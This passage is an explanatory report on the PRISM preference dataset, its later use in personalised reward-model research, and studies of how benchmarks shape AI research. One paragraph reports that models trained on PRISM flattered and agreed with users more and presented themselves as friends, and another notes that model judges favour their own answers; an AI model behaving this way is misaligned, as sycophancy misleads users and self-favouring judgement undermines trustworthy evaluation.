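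The team then asked each participant to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about something that mattered to them, and two about something controversial in their community. The participant wrote an opening prompt, and up to four models replied, drawn at random from a pool of 21. The participant rated each reply by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The software recorded the position as a number from 1 to 100 but hid it from participants so that earlier ratings would not influence later ones.

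The highest-rated model continued the conversation, offering two replies at each turn for the participant to rate. Afterwards, participants rated possible reasons for their choice and described what an ideal conversation would have been like. Their ratings of these reasons correlated only weakly with what they had called important in the survey. A developer who only surveys people about what they want may therefore learn little about which answers they will choose.

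The 8,011 conversations produced 68,371 ratings, each linked to the rater's profile. Of the 1,500 participants, 104 completed only the survey.

Most earlier datasets recorded only which of two answers a person preferred. Ratings also show how strong the preference was. A simple comparison would record scores of 90 and 20 the same way as scores of 61 and 60. Researchers can still convert ratings into rankings later.

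The disadvantage of sliders is that people use them differently. One participant may give two answers 75 and 70 while another gives them 20 and 5. The second person may be a harsher judge, or may belong to a community that the models serve badly, and researchers cannot tell which from the scores alone. Individuals were fairly consistent. When the same person rated identical answers to the same prompt, the scores differed by a median of 1 point and an average of 5.8. In hindsight, Kirk and colleagues thought it might have been wiser to ask for rankings as well.

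### Recruitment, pay and consent

The team recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, between 22 November and 22 December 2023. It paid £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average, and the estimated cost for all participants was £14,850.

A University of Oxford ethics committee approved the study. The consent form warned participants that the models might produce biased or harmful text, and explained that the team would publish participants' data under ID numbers instead of names. Participants had 14 days to withdraw their data. These protections matter because people discussed abortion, religion and disputes at work, and someone who knew them might recognise them from their profiles. The terms of use forbid attempts to identify participants.

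Prolific could supply census-matched samples only for the United Kingdom and the United States, and the team opened 300 places for each. Two cyberattacks then interrupted the conversations. Prolific gave some of the interrupted participants' places to new people, and when the original participants returned, the samples grew to 386 in the United States and 341 in the United Kingdom. One passage of the paper swaps these figures. The US sample still had too many white and middle-aged people, so the team also prepared smaller subsets of 230 Americans and 243 Britons that match the census better.

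Elsewhere, participants from a few countries often represent a whole region. All of Prolific's eligible workers in Africa lived in South Africa, and 94% of PRISM's Middle Eastern participants came from Israel. PRISM's participants were born in 75 countries but lived in 38, and 42% were born in the United States or the United Kingdom. PRISM has a much broader group of raters than the early datasets, but it is a poor guide to what people in Africa or the Middle East want from a chatbot.

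### Who raised which topics

Kirk and colleagues used the data in three case studies. In the first, they tested whether different people start different conversations. Software grouped the opening prompts by meaning, placing 70% in 22 topics and leaving the rest unassigned. The team used regression to estimate how each personal characteristic changed the chance of raising a topic, holding the other characteristics and the type of conversation constant.

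At the 1% significance level, 11% of the estimates were significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Identity therefore had some effect, though the team could not detect one for most combinations of group and topic. Women and non-binary participants discussed gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, and older people talked more about elections and travel. Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region.

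The instructions also strongly influenced what participants discussed. When asked to choose a controversial subject, they talked about abortion and the Israel–Palestine conflict, but when free to choose any subject, they asked for recipes and travel tips. PRISM's mix of topics therefore partly reflects the researchers' instructions and should not be taken as representative of what people normally ask chatbots.

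PRISM participants from different backgrounds often asked the same question. In one cluster of prompts, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists. Three people who received the one-word answer "yes" rated it 71, 17 and 17. Their beliefs may not explain this gap, because some of the disagreement in PRISM evidently has little to do with values. Eight people who typed "hello" and received the same polite greeting gave it scores from 21 to 100.

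### How model rankings depend on people and topics

In the second case study, the team ranked the 21 models by converting ratings into contests between pairs of models. If a participant rates four answers 80, 62, 60 and 15, there are six contests. The first answer wins all three of its contests and the last loses all three. The answers rated 62 and 60 tie because the team ignored gaps of five points or less.

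The team then applied pairwise rank centrality, which resembles Google's original method of ranking web pages. In this method, a hypothetical user starts with one model and repeatedly considers another at random, switching to it with a probability equal to its share of wins against the current one. A model's score is the share of time the user spends with it in the long run.

Take three invented models. A wins 60% of its contests against B and 60% against C, and B wins 80% against C. A user who is with A considers B half the time and switches in 40% of those cases, so the probability of moving from A to B is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The other probabilities follow in the same way:

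| Current model | Next: A | Next: B | Next: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

In the long run, the user must arrive at each model as often as they leave it. If a, b and c are the three scores, this means that

0.4a = 0.3b + 0.3c and 0.4b = 0.2a + 0.4c.

Since the scores add up to 1, a = 0.43, b = 0.39 and c = 0.18. A and B both win 60% of their contests on average, but A ranks higher because it beats B, a stronger opponent than C. If another group prefers B to A in 60% of contests and agrees with the first group about everything else, the scores become 0.31 for A, 0.53 for B and 0.16 for C, so changing one pairing reverses the top two.

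Kirk and colleagues found shifts like this in the real data, using 1,246 participants who had each held the same number of conversations of each type. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall. Mistral 7B rose seven places in Africa, and Llama 7B fell seven in Asia. Zephyr 7B, a small open model, did very well on controversial subjects but not in unguided conversations, and Anthropic's Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern.

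The regional results are weak. In the team's tests, random samples of 100 people could hardly separate the top ten models, and only 60 of PRISM's participants were born in Asia. Sixty people provide about eight comparisons per pair of models, so chance could easily move a model several places in the ranking.

The rankings also differed from those of Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare anonymous models. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM, perhaps because Chatbot Arena's users ask more about programming and other practical tasks. Ratings were almost three points higher for each extra 100 characters in a response and nine points lower for refusals, but all the features the team tested explained only 6% of the variation.

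The team also reports that in 73% of cases where at least one model refused to answer, participants chose a model that had not refused. If one of four models refuses, a random choice would pick one of the others 75% of the time, so this isn't good evidence that people dislike refusals.

### How the choice of raters affects everyone else

In the third case study, a small group chose a model on behalf of a whole population. The team drew raters at random, found the model with the highest average rating among them, and looked up how the wider population had rated it. They repeated this many times for different kinds of group.

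The choice of raters can affect which model is chosen. Suppose 60% of a population rates model X at 80 and model Y at 70, while the other 40% rates X at 40 and Y at 65. Raters drawn only from the majority will choose X, and average satisfaction across the whole population will be 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 40 = 64. A representative group will choose Y, which raises the average to 68 because the minority gains 25 points while the majority loses only 10.

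In the US sample, groups of 100 tended to make better choices for the population than groups of 10. Groups consisting only of men tended to choose models that women and non-binary people liked less. Groups of 100 white people seemed to choose better for the population as a whole than representative groups of 100 did, but their choices left non-white participants worse off, which a developer who looked only at average satisfaction would have missed.

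Participants chose the most popular model in the US sample 45% of the time when it was among the opening answers, compared with about 25% for a random choice among four. They must be less likely to prefer it to all 20 rivals. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model is likely to satisfy everyone. That is probably right, but the 45% doesn't reflect only disagreement about values. People with identical tastes would also choose different models if each answered some questions well and others badly.

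Ideally, the team would have trained a separate model on each group's feedback. The experiment is only a rough substitute for that, and it cannot separate differences in what people like from differences in what they talk about.

### What the ratings leave out

About 99% of the text in PRISM is in English, and all the participants were internet users doing paid tasks. The team told the models to keep their answers to 50 words so that length would not sway the ratings, but the answers averaged 89 words. Even that is short for a chatbot, so researchers can learn little from the data about how people judge long explanations or documents.

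The models in PRISM date from 2023, and the team said from the start that it would not update the dataset. Old models are less of a problem for PRISM than for DecodingTrust, because PRISM also records what people asked and wanted. But developers had already trained many of the models with human feedback, and participants could choose only from the models' answers.

Kirk and colleagues also doubt that satisfying people's preferences is the same as doing them good. Some participants wanted models to seem more human, although there is evidence that this can cause harm. Others may have kept talking to a badly behaved model because it was more entertaining. The team calls the participation "thin" because people could give opinions but had no power over any model a company released.

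### Research on personal preferences

PRISM's profiles and ID numbers made it useful for research on personalised reward models, which took off in 2025. These models are meant to predict what a particular user will prefer. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) describes a method that infers a short persona from a user's earlier choices. The method could produce personas for 59% of the training entries from PRISM but only 18% of those from Chatbot Arena, where most users had left too little data.

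Researchers have also turned part of PRISM into PersonalRewardBench, a benchmark with a fixed task and metric. It converts the ratings into pairs of answers, leaves out pairs with very similar ratings, and scores a reward model on how often it picks the answer the person preferred. *P-GenRM* (2026) uses PersonalRewardBench to evaluate another personalised method.

Predicting the preferences of people outside the training data is difficult. *PEBS* (2026) trained a reward model on 1,113 PRISM participants and tested it on 278 others. The model picked the preferred answer in 64% of pairs, where guessing would get 50%. A model about one-fourteenth the size did only three percentage points worse. Size therefore seems to help little, as one would expect if many choices depend on individual taste or on noise in the ratings.

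Some researchers found PRISM unsuitable for their methods. *Drift* (2025) points out that no participant contributed more than 50 usable examples, too few to build a reliable reward model for one person. It also questions whether people's descriptions of themselves match the preferences behind their ratings. The method in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) needs many users to judge the same prompts, but PRISM's participants wrote their own, so the researchers kept PRISM's users, prompts and answers and had a language model simulate the preferences. A count of papers using PRISM would include this one, even though it replaced the human judgements, the most expensive part of the dataset.

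### The same people two years later

The best test of PRISM as training data is in *PRISM-X*, by Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026). In September 2025, they invited PRISM participants to return, and 530 people from 52 countries talked to four models without knowing which was which.

Two of the models were versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 that the team had trained on PRISM by direct preference optimisation. This method dispenses with the reward model and adjusts the language model to reduce

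−log σ( β [ log(p₁ / q₁) − log(p₂ / q₂) ] ),

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x). Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the model in training gives to the preferred and the rejected answer, and q₁ and q₂ are the original model's probabilities. The setting β controls how far the new model can depart from the old one. Before training, p and q are equal and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.22 when β is 1.

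One model learned from everyone's ratings together. A second also learned ten extra input vectors for each participant, so it could answer the same prompt differently for different people. A third received a written description of the participant in its instructions, and the fourth was the ordinary Llama model, which Meta had already trained on other human preferences.

| Model | Favourite after one answer | Rating compared with ordinary Llama |
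|---|---|---|
| Trained on PRISM, personalised | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on PRISM, pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Ordinary Llama | 22.0% | |
| Llama with a description of the user | 17.7% | −3.6 |

These participants clearly preferred the models trained on PRISM, and most of the gain came without personalisation. Tailoring a model to the individual added about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, though the benefit might have been larger with more data per person. Participants may also have returned to their favourite subjects, in which case the model trained on everyone's pooled feedback would already have learned what suited them.

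The experiment does not show that the diversity of PRISM's raters caused the gain. The team would have needed a fifth model, trained on the same amount of feedback from a narrow group, to test this. The trained models also wrote longer answers, and much of the pooled model's advantage disappeared once the team adjusted for length.

The results support the earlier doubts about preferences and wellbeing. Models trained on PRISM flattered and agreed with users half a point more on a ten-point scale, and did more to present themselves as a friend. Participants rated answers with these traits higher. The study did not follow people long enough to show whether such answers harmed them, but it shows how training on quick judgements can encourage flattery.

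Kirk and colleagues also tested simulated users by having GPT-4o play each participant. The simulated users ranked the four models in nearly the same order as the humans did, but they were much worse at matching individual preferences. GPT-4o identified a participant's favourite model 40% of the time when it read that person's actual conversations and 32% of the time when it held its own, compared with 25% for guessing. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. The simulated users also avoided subjects such as abortion and strongly favoured whichever model was listed first. GPT-4o is an old model and later simulators may do better, but these results are a reason for caution about studies that replace PRISM's participants with a language model.

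### Diverse people, similar answers

Researchers at Meta (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) raised a more basic objection in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, arguing that a dataset needs diverse answers as well as diverse raters. Suppose people ask a chatbot for help with grief, and some would like a reply that mentions their faith. If all four answers are secular, researchers cannot learn about this preference from the choices people make.

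The team surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, asking them to choose among answers it had written to express different values. Preferences varied widely within every country. The team then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. Their answers in English were almost always secular and emphasised self-expression over security, and matched only 41% of the human preference scores.

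To test the effect on training, the researchers paired PRISM's opening prompts with different sets of answers. A GPT-4o judge picked the answer closest to a given value, such as tradition, and the team trained models on those choices. Models trained on PRISM's original answers expressed the chosen value hardly more often than before. The team then asked one model to write four answers that "represent diverse values". Models trained on these answers beat the original models in roughly 70–90% of comparisons.

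The experiment shows convincingly that using 21 models did not provide enough variety. Kirk and colleagues had expected a range of models to diversify the answers, but had also warned that developers' earlier training would limit what participants could choose. Because the judge replaced PRISM's raters, the experiment does not rule out differences in values in their ratings.

Zhang and colleagues used the new way of generating answers to build Community Alignment, a much larger dataset that also corrects several of PRISM's other weaknesses:

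| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Countries | 75 (by birth) | 5 |
| Sets of answers judged | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Share not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Median sets per person | 19 | 67 |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | at least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

PRISM still covers many more countries. Community Alignment is better for studying disagreement, because many people judged exactly the same answers.

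This is good evidence that PRISM influenced later research. Zhang and colleagues used its prompts, tested its main design choice and built a dataset that avoids the problem they found. But the two projects had some connections. A Meta grant helped pay for PRISM, and Adina Williams, a Meta researcher who co-wrote the PRISM paper, gave feedback on Community Alignment. Interest in the subject was also growing before PRISM. In 2023, Anthropic published an experiment that used public input to write principles for a model.

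### What developers changed

OpenAI has consulted the public about how its models should behave, but its published accounts of this mainly concern its written rules. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reports that pilot studies with around 1,000 people led to some changes in the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of the behavior it wants from its models.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a second consultation, also with about 1,000 participants, who lived in 19 countries. They ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices. Three of the four answers were meant to represent different opinions, much as in Community Alignment. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with theirs about 80% of the time. Disagreements were most common over political and sexual content and over criticism of conspiracy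 theories.

OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, postponed others, and rejected some for reasons of principle or practicality. It did not ask the participants whether the final wording reflected their views. The consultation changed a rulebook, but that alone does not show that it changed how OpenAI trained its models. The announcement does not credit PRISM, so the similar design may have come from elsewhere.

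*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a later dataset from OpenAI researchers, records people's reasons as well as their choices. It pairs contested prompts with criteria that members of the public helped create. Scores based on these criteria predicted people's out-of-sample rankings of answers. Researchers can therefore examine the values behind a preference, which PRISM's numerical ratings do not reveal directly.

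*Apertus* (2025), the report on an open language model from Switzerland, provides the most direct evidence of a developer using PRISM. The model's developers added prompts from PRISM's values and controversy conversations to a collection of 72,698 controversial prompts for training. PRISM has 8,011 opening prompts, so its share of the collection was at most 11% if the developers used only opening prompts. Other language models and an early version of Apertus generated new answers, which an AI judge scored against a set of principles. PRISM's participants thus influenced which prompts were used to train Apertus, but their ratings did not determine which answers the training favoured.

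PRISM's licence may discourage commercial developers from using the ratings. It permits commercial use of the text participants wrote, including their prompts, but not of the models' answers, which are also subject to the terms of the companies that developed the models. The ratings are of little use without the answers they refer to.

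## Studies of whether benchmarks change what researchers do, 2021 to 2026

Records of individual projects can show that somebody used ClimSim, DecodingTrust or PRISM. Finding out whether benchmarks redirect whole fields also requires estimating what researchers would have done without them. Economists have made such estimates for access to satellite images, genes and laboratory mice. Studies of AI benchmarks have relied on counts of dataset use, interviews and company announcements, which are weaker evidence of cause and effect but concern benchmarks directly.

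### Natural experiments on access to data

In a natural experiment, an event unrelated to researchers' interests gives some of them data before others. NASA's Landsat satellites have photographed the Earth's surface since 1972, but clouds and technical failures left gaps in the early coverage, so some regions had usable images years before others. The economist Abhishek Nagaraj used these gaps as a natural experiment to study gold exploration, because geologists can look for promising rock formations in the images.

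The method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose that explorers make ten discoveries a decade in each of two groups of regions. The first group then gets images and its discoveries rise to 18, while the second group gets none and its discoveries rise to 12. Higher gold prices and better drills would have affected both groups, so the second group's rise is an estimate of what would have happened anyway. The effect of the images is

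(18 − 10) − (12 − 10) = 6 discoveries.

The estimate is reliable only if both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. That is plausible, since cloud cover in the 1970s had little to do with how much gold was underground. Nagaraj reported in 2022 that the images nearly doubled the rate of significant discoveries, and that newcomers' share of the market rose from about 10% to 25%.

Nagaraj, Esther Shears and Mathijs de Vaan also examined around 24,000 scientific papers that used Landsat images. After the images became cheaper and easier to share, scientists published more and better papers using them. Scientists in poorer countries and at lower-ranked institutions benefited disproportionately. Those who started using the images then tended to study neglected regions close to home and to introduce new topics. Because the price fell everywhere at once, its effect is harder to isolate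 than the effect of cloud cover.

Two studies from biology also suggest that easier access to data and materials increases later research. The company Celera sequenced some human genes before the public Human Genome Project did, and restricted use of the data until the public project had sequenced them too. Heidi Williams compared these genes with others that the public project sequenced in the same period, and estimated that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20–30%. Fiona Murray and colleagues studied agreements from the late 1990s in which DuPont gave academics easier access to certain genetically engineered mice. Research building on those mice increased, and much of the increase came from researchers exploring new directions.

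These results apply fairly well to ClimSim, which gave outsiders free data that few of them could have afforded to produce. They apply poorly to DecodingTrust, because anybody can write test questions, and a set of questions becomes important only when other people care about the scores.

Landsat also had no leaderboard. Scientists could use the same image to study deforestation, floods or the growth of a city, whereas a benchmark comes with a set question and rewards the best answer. A benchmark might therefore attract new researchers but narrow what they work on. Nagaraj and three other economists found something similar in an online experiment in which people searched for the most valuable of several options. When participants received accurate data about an option that was good but not the best, they explored less and could end up worse off than with no data. The experiment was very different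 from a scientific career, but it provides randomised evidence that data can distract people from better options as well as help them.

The studies of AI benchmarks discussed below have no comparison group like Nagaraj's unmapped regions. The withdrawal of a dataset for reasons unrelated to its scientific value could provide one. Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M, a large collection of face photographs, after objections about privacy. Researchers could compare later work on problems that depended on this dataset with later work on similar problems that did not. The comparison would be imperfect because old copies kept circulating and the same objections may have discouraged work on face recognition in general.

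### How dataset use became concentrated

In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) studied which datasets machine-learning researchers use. In June 2021 they downloaded the records of Papers with Code, a website that lists papers along with their datasets and results. The main analysis covers 49,008 uses of 2,063 datasets in 133 research tasks, such as image generation.

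They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄).

Here xᵢ is the number of times papers on a task used dataset i, n is the number of datasets and x̄ is the average number of uses. The result is 0 if papers use all the datasets equally and approaches 1 if nearly all the papers use the same dataset. The formula gives values that are too low when there are few datasets, so the team multiplied the result by n/(n − 1).

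For example, if papers used a task's four datasets 7, 1, 1 and 1 times, the most-used dataset differs by 6 from each of the other three. Counting each pair in both directions gives a total difference of 36. The average number of uses is 2.5, so G = 36 / (2 × 16 × 2.5) = 0.45, and the correction raises it to 0.60.

This is also the median for real tasks in 2020. After adjusting for each task's size, age and other stable characteristics, the team estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. In the example, a shift from 5, 3, 1 and 1, which gives a coefficient of 0.47, to 7, 1, 1 and 1 would be a slightly larger rise than this. The increase was weaker in language processing, where the direction of the change depended on the choice of statistical model.

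Researchers also borrow many datasets from other tasks. ImageNet, for example, began as a test of object recognition, but people who build image generators use it too. The table gives the median task in each category.

| Category | Share of uses that involve borrowed datasets | Share of datasets made for the task |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 57.8% | 62.5% |
| Computer vision | 71.9% | 53.3% |
| General methods | 74.1% | 52.6% |
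| Language processing | 27.4% | 76.0% |

In a typical task, most of the datasets were made for that task, but most papers use datasets made for other tasks. In image generation, an extreme case, only 7.49% of papers evaluate models on a dataset made for that task. Creating a suitable benchmark is evidently not enough to make researchers switch to it.

Koch and colleagues credited each dataset to its last author's institution and found that datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of 43,140 uses. They suggest a possible cycle in which successful benchmarks bring prestige to the institutions that made them, and that prestige attracts more users.

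Koch and colleagues argue that benchmarks could let a few powerful organisations influence a field's research agenda, but acknowledge that testing this was beyond the scope of their paper. Of the eight leading face recognition datasets, four were funded only by companies, the US military or the Chinese government, and these four accounted for about a third of the uses.

The counts are good evidence that a few datasets dominate, but much weaker evidence that those datasets changed what researchers planned to work on. Someone who has already decided to work on face recognition has to compare results with earlier work, and will naturally choose the dataset that earlier work used. The analysis covers which datasets people chose within a task, so it cannot show whether a dataset led them to the task.

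Papers with Code was also an imperfect record, compiled by volunteers and by software that could count a paper as using a dataset because the dataset's name appeared several times. Koch and colleagues discarded uses where the paper and the dataset had no task in common, and the results barely changed under other ways of cleaning the data. The study period ends before NeurIPS opened its Datasets and Benchmarks track and before ChatGPT was released. Koch and colleagues welcomed the track but doubted that rewarding people for new datasets would be enough to spread use more widely, and they recommended funding dataset work at poorer institutions.

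### The monoculture argument

In their history of AI, Koch and Peterson make the bolder claim that benchmarking helped one method crowd out the rest. Their interviewees included the officials who introduced scored contests at DARPA, inventors of several important algorithms, researchers at large technology companies, and prominent critics of deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers).

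Koch and Peterson checked what they heard by analysing about 90,000 papers from 14 leading AI conferences between 1993 and 2018. They searched titles, abstracts and topic labels for keywords associated with five approaches to AI, then used a statistical model to estimate the rate of new papers on each approach and when that rate changed. The number of new deep learning papers began to rise sharply in 2013, the year after AlexNet's win, while output on the other approaches stayed roughly level.

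Researchers went on publishing about as many papers on the other approaches as before. The share of papers on those approaches shrank because the field was growing very fast and nearly all the growth was in deep learning. Readers might wrongly take the word "monoculture" to mean that researchers abandoned the other approaches.

Koch and Peterson explain the change roughly as follows:

1. Reviewers and colleagues come to treat a record score as the main sign of an important result.
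2. The safest way to get a record score is to make a small improvement to the method that already holds the record.
3. After 2012 that method was usually a neural network, and making the network and its training data larger reliably raised the score.
4. Larger networks required computers and data that only big companies could afford, so these companies gained influence over the field.
5. Other standards for judging a method, such as simplicity or how easily people can understand it, counted for less.

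As an example of the fifth step, they cite a change in how researchers presented results. Early machine learning papers often included a curve of accuracy against the number of training examples, so methods that learned from little data got credit for it. Tables of final accuracy have largely replaced these curves.

A revised version of the paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, describes benchmarking and deep learning as a "symbiosis". Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, and large networks were the most accurate. The networks were also so hard to understand that reviewers had trouble judging them in any other way, so researchers depended on benchmarks even more.

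The argument is plausible and fits what the interviewees remembered, but they already knew the outcome when they were interviewed. A keyword count shows which methods people wrote about, but not why they chose them. There is also no second AI field that developed without benchmarks to use as a comparison.

### Computing power and industry money

Koch and Peterson's chronology is a problem for any account that gives benchmarks most of the credit or blame. DARPA's contests began in 1987, but no approach took over during the next 25 years. Decision trees and Bayesian networks were fashionable in the 1980s and early 1990s, followed by support vector machines and, in the 2000s, another family of Bayesian models. Researchers compared all of them on benchmarks.

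Koch and Peterson explain this variety partly by the scarcity of data and computing power, which kept all the approaches about equally accurate. Peer review and theory also still mattered alongside accuracy. Then graphics processors and large labelled datasets arrived, and neural networks could exploit them in a way the other approaches could not. On this account, computing power explains the timing much better than benchmarks do. Benchmarks may explain why so many people accepted the result within a year or two, when earlier disputes between schools of AI had lasted decades.

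Industry money is harder to separate from either. Companies paid for the computers, hired the researchers and had products that needed better image and speech recognition. *Position* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026), an essay on the costs of relying on benchmarks, cites research by Klinger and others which found that AI research had narrowed, and that work involving companies was less diverse and more influential than academic work. If companies favour methods that need a lot of data and computing, the field could have narrowed in much the same way even if research had been evaluated differently.

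They also cite an analysis of 41 million papers, which found that scientists who use AI tools publish more but collectively study a narrower range of topics. The analysis covered the natural sciences, where leaderboards are uncommon, so research can evidently narrow without leaderboards.

Lotfi and colleagues nevertheless believe that benchmarks make the problem worse. They borrow the biological term exaptation, for a trait that evolved for one purpose and later served another. Jaw bones in the ancestors of mammals, for instance, became part of the middle ear. Research ideas can also find new uses, but only if somebody keeps pursuing them in the meantime, and researchers may abandon an idea that scores badly on current tests.

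Their main historical example is machine translation. Researchers had tried neural networks for it by 1997, but statistical methods based on counting phrases dominated the field until the mid-2010s. A newcomer with a different approach had to compete with systems that others had spent years tuning to the same tests, which probably discouraged some people. But the networks of 1997 were worse translators, because computers were slow and training data scarce, so the tests ranked the methods of the time correctly. The rankings did not show which method would improve most with faster computers.

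Another of their examples is "Generative Adversarial Nets" (2014), which introduced a way to generate images by training one network to fool another. The paper did not claim to outperform existing methods, and one reviewer doubted that it was strong enough for NeurIPS. The conference accepted it anyway, and it became one of the most cited papers in machine learning. Reviewers in 2014 were still willing to publish a promising idea without a record score, so this example counts against the theory at least as much as for it.

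The third example is the U-Net, the type of network that later ran stably inside the ClimSim climate model. Its inventors designed it to outline cells in microscope images, and others adapted it for generating pictures. Lotfi and colleagues present it as an idea that proved useful beyond its original purpose. But the U-Net first became known partly by winning a contest on cell images, so in this case a benchmark helped keep an idea in use until people found other uses for it. Many small benchmarks in different subjects may protect variety better than a few that everybody uses.

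### Hardt's defence of benchmarks

Moritz Hardt defends benchmarks in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Hardt lists the usual complaints, including narrow research goals, gaming, bias and the exploitation of data workers, and accepts them all. Hardt finds it particularly convincing that benchmarks give large companies an advantage. But Hardt argues that machine learning has made enormous progress, mostly through competition on benchmarks, so benchmarks must "in some sense" have worked.

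This argument is weak on its own, because progress and benchmarks could coincide for other reasons, such as faster chips. Hardt admits that it is an observation made in hindsight. There is better evidence that model rankings carry over from one dataset to another. CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories such as frogs and trucks, appears in more than 15,000 papers on Papers with Code. Popular models rank in largely the same order on it as on ImageNet, although statisticians would have expected so much reuse of one small test set to produce misleading results.

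CIFAR-10 also suggests how a benchmark can influence methods in everyday work. Because the dataset was small, developers could quickly try many designs on it and then test the most promising ones on ImageNet. Hardt repeats a story that some of the best ImageNet designs began this way, but he calls it folklore. If the story is true, developers used results on the small benchmark to choose which designs to try on the large one.

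Hardt addresses a largely different question from Koch and Peterson. Stable rankings are good evidence that the methods ranked higher on benchmarks were better than the others entered, but Koch and Peterson worry about methods that nobody developed far enough to enter. The neural networks in Hardt's comparisons all came from the same competitive tradition, so ranking them cannot show whether a different tradition would have produced something better.

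Language models are harder to compare because some have trained on more material like the test than others. Hardt suggests training every model on the same practice material before testing it. Outsiders can do this with models they are able to train further, but for most commercial models they would need the developer's cooperation.

Judging the answers is becoming harder too. When models are at least as good as the people checking them, developers are tempted to use another model as the judge. Model judges favour their own answers, and according to Hardt, for frontier models even the best possible statistical correction helps no more than doubling the number of answers checked by people.

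### What companies report

Academic papers no longer show which benchmarks matter most to the developers of leading models, since many of these developers announce results in blog posts and press releases. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) examined the announcements of 139 models released in 2025 by eleven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The announcements highlighted 231 benchmarks.

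Of these benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appeared in the announcements of only one developer, and 89 appeared for only one model. The most frequent was AIME 2025, a mathematics contest for US high-school students, which appeared in 46.8% of the announcements. The tenth most frequent appeared in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%.

To rank benchmarks by popularity, the team used

√(number of developers × number of models),

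so that a company with many releases could not push its favourites to the top. A benchmark that one company highlights for 25 models scores √25 = 5. One that five companies each highlight for five models also appears 25 times, but scores √125 ≈ 11.

Baack and colleagues describe benchmark use as fragmented, while Koch and colleagues found growing concentration. The two findings are compatible because in both cases a few benchmarks are very popular and many others are hardly used. The Gini coefficient mainly reflects the gap between these groups, while the 63.2% figure describes only the rarely used benchmarks. The studies also cover different people and periods, so they do not show that concentration has fallen since 2020.

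DecodingTrust is not in *benchmarking cultures 25*, the list that Baack, Buschek and Bohacek released with their paper. PRISM is very probably also absent. The list includes only two benchmarks of people's general preferences, both from 2024, and AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard-Auto fit that description. PRISM also has no single score that a company could put in an announcement.

The absence of the two resources reflects what companies put in announcements more than the resources themselves. Baack and colleagues write that none of the 231 benchmarks addresses bias, harm or safety, which is slightly too strong, because the list includes HealthBench and their own definition of health benchmarks mentions safety. Still, companies clearly do not use safety scores to advertise models. They usually put them in model cards, the longer technical documents that accompany a release, which the team deliberately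 left out. Microsoft, which used DecodingTrust for its Phi-3 models in 2024, was not among the eleven developers in the study.

The announcements are also inconsistent about what the benchmarks measure. The LiveCodeBench paper describes the benchmark as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that featured it presented it that way. Others used it as evidence of reasoning or agentic skill, and xAI once listed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

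Published criticism seems to make little difference. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the test's mentions in 2025 came after this report.

All this casts doubt on whether a typical benchmark influences how these companies develop their models. A company can run dozens of tests on a finished model and announce the ones on which it did best, in which case the model's strengths determine the choice of benchmark. Records of which scores developers watched during training would help settle the question, but announcements do not include them. The few benchmarks that many rivals report are the most likely to influence development, because leaving one out is conspicuous.

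The team classifies ten of the fifteen most popular benchmarks as tests of mathematics, though one of the ten, GPQA Diamond, consists entirely of physics, chemistry and biology questions. Mathematics is convenient for both training and testing because answers are easy to check, so its popularity does not show that the benchmarks drew companies to it.

The direction of influence is also uncertain for newer kinds of benchmark. All twelve benchmarks of strategic planning in the data date from 2025, as do seven of the thirteen that test whether a model can use software tools. Companies were already developing and selling AI agents by then, so these tests probably followed the companies' interests more than they created them.

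Baack and colleagues also report that for mathematics, coding and general reasoning, the share of benchmarks published in 2025 was lower than the share published in 2024. They treat this as a sign that companies were losing interest in new tests of these skills. But some decline was almost inevitable, because a benchmark published in November 2025 had only a few weeks to appear in that year's announcements.

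### How quickly benchmarks saturate

A benchmark can reward a better method only while its scores distinguish between good methods. Akhtar and colleagues studied language-model benchmarks and found that 42.9% of those less than two years old were already highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. ImageNet scores, by contrast, improved steadily for most of a decade.

The difference between the age groups is small and not statistically significant. It may also understate how quickly benchmarks become too easy. Akhtar and colleagues included only benchmarks with reasonably current leaderboards, and people tend to stop updating a leaderboard once this happens. The old benchmarks in the sample are therefore the ones that lasted unusually well. A better study would follow a group of benchmarks from release and record when each stopped separating the top models.

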